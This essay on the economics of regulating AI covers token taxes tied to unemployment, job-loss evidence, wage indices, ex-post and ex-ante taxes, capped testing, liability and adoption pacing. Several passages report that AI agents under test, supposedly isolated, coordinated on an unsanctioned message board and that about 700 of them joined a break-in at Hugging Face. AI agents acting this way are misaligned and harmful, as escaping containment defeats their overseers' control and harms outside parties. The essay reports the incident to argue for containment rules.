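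Growiec and colleagues prove when AI should be taxed and when it should be subsidized, but not by how much. Their result can conflict with Choi and Connell's wage rule. If average real wages fell while office work still paid better than manual work, Choi and Connell would tax AI, while Growiec and colleagues would probably subsidize it. American office workers still earn more than manual workers on average, so Growiec and colleagues' model probably doesn't support a tax on AI today.

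### Representative Casar's token tax

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill, would tie an AI tax to unemployment. Representative Greg Casar introduced it on August 6 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, and it went to two House committees. Ro Khanna joined as a cosponsor two weeks later. PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, lists no votes on the bill in its summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

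A company that develops or sells access to a large AI model would pay 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including certain deals with related companies, whichever is larger. The token amount is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as they might be for a company that gives away most of its service. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, adds that a company running an open-weight model would pay if it used the model to cut its workforce costs.

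These rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they rise as unemployment goes above that. PRIA identifies the measure as U-4, which counts unemployed people and those who have stopped looking because they believe there is no work for them. All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to create jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure.

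The tax would therefore apply even if unemployment were low or AI were creating jobs. Serena Booth, a computer scientist quoted by Casar's office, says the tax would raise little money if the predictions of mass job losses were wrong. But it could still raise a lot, because revenue depends on how much AI companies sell, and AI that makes workers more productive might sell extremely well.

Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, wants the tax both to slow job losses and to pay for new jobs. At the starting rates, it would probably do little to slow job losses. If companies passed a 3 percent tax on to customers, AI use would fall by about 0.2 to 0.9 percent, going by the rough estimates from OpenRouter and Anthropic.

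The tax might not pay for many jobs either. Employing a million people at 60,000 dollars each would cost 60 billion dollars a year, and a 3 percent tax would raise that much only if annual AI sales reached 2 trillion dollars. Casar's model is the Universal Service Fund, a charge on telephone companies that the government adjusts every quarter to cover the cost of the fund's programmes. The bill instead uses a formula based on unemployment to set the rate, regardless of what the jobs cost. The money could also come from elsewhere. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) suggests that taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue if AI displaces human labour.

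Linking the spending to unemployment makes sense, because someone who loses a job in an ordinary recession needs work just as much as someone replaced by AI. That reasoning doesn't apply to a corrective tax. The pandemic pushed American unemployment to almost 15 percent in April 2020, and a formula like this one would have raised the tax on AI companies even though they had not caused the increase. The bill lets the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might cover a pandemic but probably not a typical recession.

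### The 1.5 million missing jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) shows how hard it would be to set such a rate. It describes a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and a group called RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that the missing workers were never hired, rather than losing jobs, and that AI may be partly responsible.

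The case for acting now is strongest for young people. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors. Graduates who can't get a first job also miss the experience that would help them get later ones. If the government waits for proof that AI is the cause, several years of graduates may already have missed that experience.

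But the missing jobs are weak evidence for a tax on AI. Irwin and Brown note that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in finance, information and business services peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. AI can hardly have replaced many office workers by then, although it may have prolonged the decline. These sectors have also kept producing more with fewer people, and a corrective tax should not discourage this unless other people are harmed.

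Employers mostly report small effects too. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which about two-thirds of respondents reported little or no change in their workforce from AI, and 14 percent said AI had reduced it. A year earlier, 32 percent had expected a reduction.

The 1.5 million figure is also sensitive to the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than that trend after 2019 even without AI, the gap shrinks by about half, and it disappears if the difference is about two-thirds of a point.

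A tax rate tied to jobs lost to AI would be just as uncertain. The missing jobs are about 4.5 percent of the number the trend predicts. If a law set 4 percentage points of tax for each percent of jobs lost to AI, the rate would be 18 percent if AI caused the whole gap and 6 percent if it caused a third. The rate would be negative if AI created more jobs than it replaced. The evidence seems good enough to justify helping new graduates, whatever caused their difficulties, but not to choose between these rates. The missing jobs would probably not affect the tax under Casar's formula at all, because slow hiring has not raised unemployment much.

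### What wages can and cannot measure

Researchers usually try to isolate AI's effect by comparing occupations that use it a lot with those that use it less. Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, do this for 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, using records of what people ask Anthropic's models to do. In the occupations most exposed to AI, they find a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. On these figures, a tax tied to wages might have risen, while one tied to unemployment would have stayed the same. Choi and Connell would allow either index, so whether AI is taxed at all could depend on which one is chosen.

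The losses were largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, and there was no significant effect on top earners. This may conflict with Growiec and colleagues' assumption that AI raises manual wages relative to cognitive ones.

More basically, a comparison between occupations can show that AI has changed relative wages without showing whether wages as a whole have risen or fallen. Under the wage rule, the choice between a tax and a subsidy depends on the overall change. Suppose AI lowers real wages by 1 percent in exposed occupations and raises them by 3 percent everywhere else, because it makes goods cheaper. The comparison shows exposed workers falling behind by 4 percentage points, although most workers are better off. The comparison can also understate the harm if displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations and push wages down there.

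National wages are no better as a basis for the tax without a way to separate out other causes. American real wages fell in 2021 and 2022 because prices rose faster than pay, so a simple rule tied to real wages would have taxed AI for inflation. Wages also react late because most employers review pay once a year and rarely cut it in money terms. This adds to the lag that any update rule has when the external cost is changing.

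The average wage can rise because people lose their jobs. If five workers earn 20 dollars an hour and five earn 40, the average is 30. If AI then replaces two of the lower-paid workers, the average rises to 32.50, and a rule based on it would subsidize AI. The average also rises when firms stop hiring beginners, which the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US think has been happening. An index that followed the same people from year to year would avoid the error caused by layoffs, but it would still leave out graduates who had never had a job.

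Congress could instead ask employers how many layoffs were due to AI. Rep. Valerie Foushee's office (2026) reports that employers cited AI in 54,694 of the more than 1.1 million job cuts announced in 2025, or about 5 percent. A bill described in *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, 2026) would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. A single employer would have little reason to lie to lower the tax, since its own report would hardly affect a national rate. But it may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales. Layoff reports also can't count people a company would have hired if it weren't using AI.

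Casar's bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours. A wrong tax rate could cost much more than that, and the data would be useful even if Congress never passed the tax.

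## Uncertain or irreversible harm, and the choice between taxes and limits

A tax based on past damage or past wages gives no protection against harm that happens for the first time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. A regulator could not have used records of earlier harm to set a tax for this. A tax on deployment would not have covered it either, because OpenAI was testing the agents and not selling their work.

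A regulator that can't fully predict the harm from a new AI system can make the developer pay after harm occurs, or charge in advance for the harm it expects. It can also limit how many people use the system until it knows more.

### A release that may reveal the harm

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) compares these options in a model with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can offer its product to everyone, to a limited group of testers, or to nobody. A test may reveal how harmful the product is, and a larger test is more likely to do so. In the second period, the developer either releases the product to everyone or withdraws it.

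The developer has no competitors, so it charges each user everything the product is worth to them. Each user harms the whole population, including the developer. The developer is at least as optimistic about that harm as the rest of society, and neither side changes its estimate when it learns that the other disagrees.

Suppose there are nine households, and the product is worth 10 dollars to each one that uses it. The regulator expects each user to cause 1.50 dollars of harm to each of ten people, the nine households and the developer. The expected harm is therefore 15 dollars per user, which exceeds the 10 dollars of value, so society would be better off without the product. An unregulated developer counts only the 1.50 dollars per user that falls on itself, so it releases the product to all nine households, and society's expected loss is 45 dollars.

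### Paying for harm after it happens

An *ex-post tax* charges the developer for harm that has occurred. In this model, the tax equals the harm to households, since the developer already bears its own share. A developer that agrees with the regulator expects to pay 13.50 dollars per user in tax and to bear 1.50 dollars of harm itself. This total is 5 dollars more than it would earn, so it does not release the product. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that when the developer and regulator share the same beliefs, the ex-post tax also leads the developer to choose the right size of test.

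Now suppose the developer expects only half as much harm. It expects to pay 6.75 dollars per user in tax and to suffer 0.75 dollars of harm itself. The total is 7.50 dollars, which leaves a profit of 2.50, so it releases the product to all nine households. The tax is the right size and charges the developer for all the harm the households suffer, but the developer decides to release the product before it knows how much it will owe.

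If the regulator was right, the developer bears the loss, provided that the government gives the tax revenue to the households. A developer that loses money this way may be more careful next time, and its choices reveal how much harm it expects. But neither effect helps much if the harm is a disaster that money can't repair.

The argument also assumes the regulator's estimate is correct. If the developer is right instead, refusing the release loses $2.50 per user, or $22.50 in total. In this example, refusal has the higher expected value only if the regulator's estimate has more than a one-in-three chance of being correct.

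### Paying for expected harm in advance

An *ex-ante tax* charges the developer for the harm that the regulator expects, whatever happens later. At 13.50 dollars per user, even a very optimistic developer would lose money by releasing the product, so the tax deters the release in this case.

It can fail in closer cases, because an optimistic developer also underestimates the harm to itself. Suppose the product is worth 14.50 dollars to each user, which is less than the 15 dollars of harm. The developer pays 13.50 dollars in tax and expects to suffer 75 cents of harm itself, so it expects to gain 25 cents and releases the product. The right tax is 14.25 dollars, which adds the 75 cents of harm to itself that the developer overlooks. To set that tax, the regulator has to know what the developer believes. It can't rely on asking, because a developer can lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

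This difficulty is fairly minor. It disappears if the harm doesn't affect the developer, a case that a later version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), adds to the model. For the final release, the regulator can also avoid the difficulty by charging nothing for a product it considers beneficial and taking all the revenue from one it considers harmful.

The size of the test is a harder problem. Suppose the original product, worth 10 dollars, is equally likely to be harmless or to do 30 dollars of harm per user. A test on m of the nine households reveals which with probability √(m/9), and the later period counts a third more than the test period. Each tester costs society 5 dollars on average. A successful test has an even chance of showing that the product is harmless, and all nine households can then use it, for a gain of 90 dollars. Counting the extra third, the information is worth 60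 dollars. Society's expected gain is

60 × √(m/9) − 5m,

which is largest with four testers, at 20 dollars.

The optimistic developer thinks the product has a three-in-four chance of being harmless, so it values the same information at 90 dollars instead of 60. Even if the tax corrects for everything else, this developer wants to test on all nine households, which reduces society's gain to 15 dollars. A higher tax would discourage it, but would make a developer with more realistic beliefs test too little. The table treats households as divisible, as the model does, and assumes the two kinds of developer are equally common.

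| Rule for the test | Testers, if the developer agrees with the regulator | Testers, if it expects half the harm | Society's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 13.50 dollars | 4 | 9 | 17.5 |
| Tax of 15.70 dollars | 1.9 | 5.4 | 18.8 |
| Tax of 16.75 dollars | 1.5 | 4 | 18.4 |
| Limit of four testers | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The best single tax rate, about 15.70 dollars, achieves 94 percent of what the limit does, so a flat tax can come close to the optimum even though it provably falls short. The gap would be wider if some developers thought their products had no risk.

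### A capped test, then approval or withdrawal

The policy that reaches the optimum in this model has two stages. If the expected harm is small, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it sets a maximum number of testers. Every developer would like to test on more people, so all of them test on exactly that number, whatever they believe. After seeing the results, the regulator approves the product or orders its withdrawal. In the example, it would also order withdrawal if the test revealed nothing, because the expected harm would still exceed the value.

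The regulator no longer needs to know the developer's belief, but to set the limit correctly it still needs its own accurate estimates of the value, the likely harm, and how quickly a test reveals that harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues note that a discontinuous tax could produce the same result. A developer that tested on exactly four households would pay nothing, and one that tested on any other number would owe more than its entire revenue from the test. Such a tax is effectively a limit. A flat rate fails in the model because it leaves the number of testers to the developer's own judgment of the risk.

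The result also depends on treating the product as already built. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), the developer first decides how far to go beyond existing technology, and going further makes the harm more uncertain. Testing and approval then fall short of the optimum, because a developer that doesn't pay for the remaining harm tends to build something too risky. A threat to reject everything except the ideal product wouldn't be credible, because once a developer had built a different product that was still beneficial, rejecting it would only hurt society.

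In the abstract of another early version, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023) recommend combining mandatory testing with liability, which they say comes close to the optimum when tests are cheap. That combination seems the safer guide for AI, since companies do choose how powerful a model to build.

Staged release already exists. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 financial regulators let firms try new products on a limited number of customers, as Britain's began doing in 2015, and that the EU's AI Act provides for similar tests. They also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a voluntary test. But a developer learns little from a release to trusted partners about what criminals would do with the same model.

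Utah began a more formal version in October 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. An AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample.

If 100 patients in the pilot have no serious problem, the true rate of serious problems could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. If 500 have none, it could be as high as 0.6 percent. That bound may be low enough for acne cream, but not for a product that could seriously harm one user in 10,000.

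Most of the risk in Utah also falls on the patients, so it is not an external cost. Economists call harm that people do to themselves by mistake an *internality*. Guerreiro and colleagues show that internalities make early release more attractive to the developer, because users who overlook the harm will pay more. If the product in the example gave its user 12 dollars of benefit and 2 dollars of harm, a user who ignored the harm would pay up to 12 dollars instead of 10. A tax on harm to outsiders would leave out the 2 dollars, but a regulator that approves products can count them.

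### Harm larger than the developer can pay for

An ex-post tax also fails when the tax owed is more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth 50 billion dollars runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected harm is 10 billion dollars a year, but the developer can lose at most 50 billion, so it expects to pay only half a billion a year. It ignores the other 95 percent of the expected harm even if it estimates the risk perfectly.

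Guerreiro and colleagues model this by capping each period's tax at that period's revenue. In the household example, a harmful product does 27 dollars of damage to households per user, but the developer can pay only the 10 dollars it earned. If the product has an even chance of being harmful, the developer expects to pay 5 dollars in tax and to suffer 1.50 dollars of harm itself. It therefore releases the product, even though it agrees with the regulator about the risk.

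An ex-ante tax still prevents the full release, because the developer pays the full 10 dollars before anyone knows whether the product is harmful. But it no longer leads the developer to run a test of the right size. Each tester should cost the developer 5 dollars, the same as it costs society. With the tax capped at 10 dollars, each tester costs the developer only 1.50 dollars, the tester's own expected harm, so the developer would test on all nine households instead of four. A direct limit on the number of testers still works.

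In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes fixing liability rather than abandoning it. Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have led to a disaster too large to compensate. The developer would then pay for the disaster risk through the smaller cases, while it still has money. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

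In the example of the 50-billion-dollar developer, the expected harm that it will never pay for is 9.5 billion dollars a year. If the same weakness in its systems causes ten smaller accidents a year, courts would have to add 950 million dollars to each award to cover this harm. The developer would then pay for the risk before any disaster happened.

The proposal has two legal difficulties. If each accident did 5 million dollars of damage, punitive damages would be 190 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition that Weil would drop.

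More fundamentally, a court would have to estimate the 1 percent, just as a regulator setting an ex-ante tax would, although the court would have an actual accident to examine. If a disaster came without smaller accidents first, the developer would never have paid for the risk. An optimistic developer would also underestimate the punitive damages, as it does any other ex-post charge.

Compulsory insurance is the half of the proposal that better addresses that last problem, because the price of cover depends on what the insurer believes. An insurer that agreed with the regulator in the household example would charge at least 13.50 dollars per user, and the optimistic developer would hold back its product. But Guerreiro and colleagues cite major insurers' efforts to exclude AI from corporate policies. If no insurer offers enough cover, the requirement is in effect a ban. If the law accepts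 a policy with a low maximum payout, the developer can again ignore the largest harms.

### Prices and quantities between updates

A limit can also beat a tax because demand can change between updates to an adaptive tax, leaving the tax out of date until the next one. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this problem in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) by comparing a fixed price with a fixed quantity when firms' costs change in ways that the regulator can't see.

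In the running example, suppose the regulator has found the right tax of 40 dollars, and the value of every unit then rises by 15 dollars. The private marginal benefit becomes 115 − q. Under the tax, the developer expands from 60 to 75 units, while under a limit of 60 it stays there. The best quantity is between the two, at 69, because the extra units are worth more but also do more harm. The table also includes the steeper external cost of 1.5q, for which the regulator starts with a tax of 60 dollars or a limit of 40 units.

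| | Marginal external cost (2/3)q | Marginal external cost 1.5q |
|---|---|---|
| Best quantity after the change | 69 | 46 |
| Quantity under the tax | 75 | 55 |
| Quantity under the limit | 60 | 40 |
| Society's loss under the tax | 30 | 101 |
| Society's loss under the limit | 67.5 | 45 |

A fall of 15 dollars gives the same losses. More generally, suppose the value of a unit changes between updates by a random amount with mean zero and variance s², and the marginal external cost rises by c dollars per unit. The average losses are then

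tax: c²s² / (2(1 + c))

limit: s² / (2(1 + c)).

The tax is better than the limit by (1 − c)s²/2. With the original external cost, where c is 2/3, the tax is better by s²/6. With the steeper one, where c is 1.5, the limit is better by s²/4. The two are equal when c is 1, because the marginal external cost then rises as fast as the private marginal benefit falls.

When demand changes, the quantity changes too much under the tax and not at all under the limit. If harm rises steeply with quantity, too many units do a lot of damage, so a limit is safer. In the extreme case, harm has a threshold. If deploying more than 70 units caused a disaster, the tax of 40 dollars would allow one as soon as demand rose by more than 10 dollars, while a limit of 60 units would prevent it.

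A change in harm alone doesn't affect the comparison, since the developer doesn't respond to it under either policy. But value and harm may change together. Suppose a better model raises the value of each unit by 15 dollars and the harm of each unit by 5. With the original external cost, the best quantity is only 66 units. The tax still gives 75 and loses 67.5 dollars, while the limit still gives 60 and loses 30.

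In the running example, a limit works better than a tax whenever the harm from each unit rises by more than a sixth as much as its value. That could easily happen when a model becomes more capable. The case for a tax is stronger when demand changes because computing gets cheaper or a competitor fails.

Faster updates reduce s² and therefore the difference between the two policies. Under Kaplow and Shavell's tax schedule, the regulator doesn't have to choose between them when only demand changes, if it knows the damage function.

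A limit also has to be set on something measurable. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested metric is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text.

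Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A company could then make its models more capable without coming closer to the limit. A tax on tokens has the same weakness when tokens don't track the harm, so both limits and taxes need a good measure.

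### How long to wait

A regulator that starts with a limit also has to decide when to raise it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for raising it slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster that does damage in every sector using it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old one. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

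Suppose the chance that a disaster will ever come is 50 percent, and that if one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to 27 percent, and after twenty years to 12 percent.

In a hypothetical sector, the old technology produces 100 dollars a year, growing by 2 percent annually, and the new one produces 120 dollars, growing by 3 percent. In a disaster, the new technology would do 1.50 dollars of damage for every dollar it produced, and there is an even chance that the sector would be stuck with it. With future income discounted at 5 percent a year, being stuck would cost 6,333 dollars. Of this, 3,333 dollars is the lost output of the old technology, and 3,000 dollars is the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

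Switching now gains 20 dollars a year. If the chance that a disaster will come is μ, the expected cost is μ × 0.1 × 0.5 × 6,333, or about 317μ dollars a year, so the sector should switch now only if μ is below 6.3 percent. But the new technology keeps improving relative to the old, so the sector doesn't have to wait for μ to fall that far. It should switch after about 19 years, when μ is 13 percent.

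A more promising technology can justify more caution. If the new technology's output grew by 4 percent a year, the damage from being stuck with it would grow at the same rate and be worth 6,000 dollars instead of 3,000. At today's level of output, the sector should then switch only if μ were below 4.3 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth eventually lowers the best rate of adoption whenever the damage outweighs the benefits.

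They find that a separate tax for each sector can produce the best path. Sectors in which a disaster would do little damage switch first, and the most dangerous ones last. If the regulator can't tax each sector separately, society can still gain from a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. In Gans's model, society can discover the harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

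Suppose full use is worth b dollars in each of two periods, and does d dollars of harm per period with probability μ, where d is larger than b. The second period counts δ times as much as the first. If everyone uses the technology in the first period, society learns whether it is harmful and can stop in the second. Full use is then worthwhile if

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0, or μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

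With a benefit of 10 dollars, a possible harm of 30 and δ at 0.9, society should allow full use if the chance of harm is below 49 percent. If there were nothing to learn, the threshold would be 33 percent. Gans finds that irreversible adoption restores much of the case for caution. In this example, it lowers the threshold for immediate full use to 21 percent.

### What divides the two views

The household example shows how much the results depend on the way society learns. As before, the product is equally likely to be harmless or to do 30 dollars of harm per user, and the later period counts a third more. The table gives the best number of households for the first release and society's expected gain.

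| How the harm becomes known | If the release is reversible | If first users cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| With time, even if nobody uses the product | 0 households, gain 60 | 0 households, gain 60 |
| Through use, in proportion to the number of users | 9 households, gain 15 | 0 households, gain 0 |
| Through use, with the first few users revealing the most | 4 households, gain 20 | 1 household, gain 6 |

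The first row follows Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that time alone reveals the harm, so early users run a risk without helping anyone learn about it. The second follows Gans's assumption that only use reveals the harm, so the regulator learns nothing by waiting. A small test makes sense mainly in the third row, which uses the same learning curve as the earlier example.

The last column also shows that irreversibility does not always rule out a test. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a single decision: allow the product if its expected value exceeds its expected harm, and otherwise forbid it. That suits an open-weight model, because anyone can copy it after publication. But if the developer can give the product to one household without giving it to the other eight, a test on that household may still be worth the risk.

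Which row applies depends on the harm. Before any customer uses a model, a laboratory can find out whether it can write working malware. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* reports Gans's view that the costs of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real use. A regulator could therefore reasonably hold back a model until it passes security tests, then release it in stages to learn about its effects on schools or jobs.

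However, laboratory testing is not always safe for outsiders. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before any release. A regulator that waits for laboratory results therefore still needs rules for how developers contain the systems they test.
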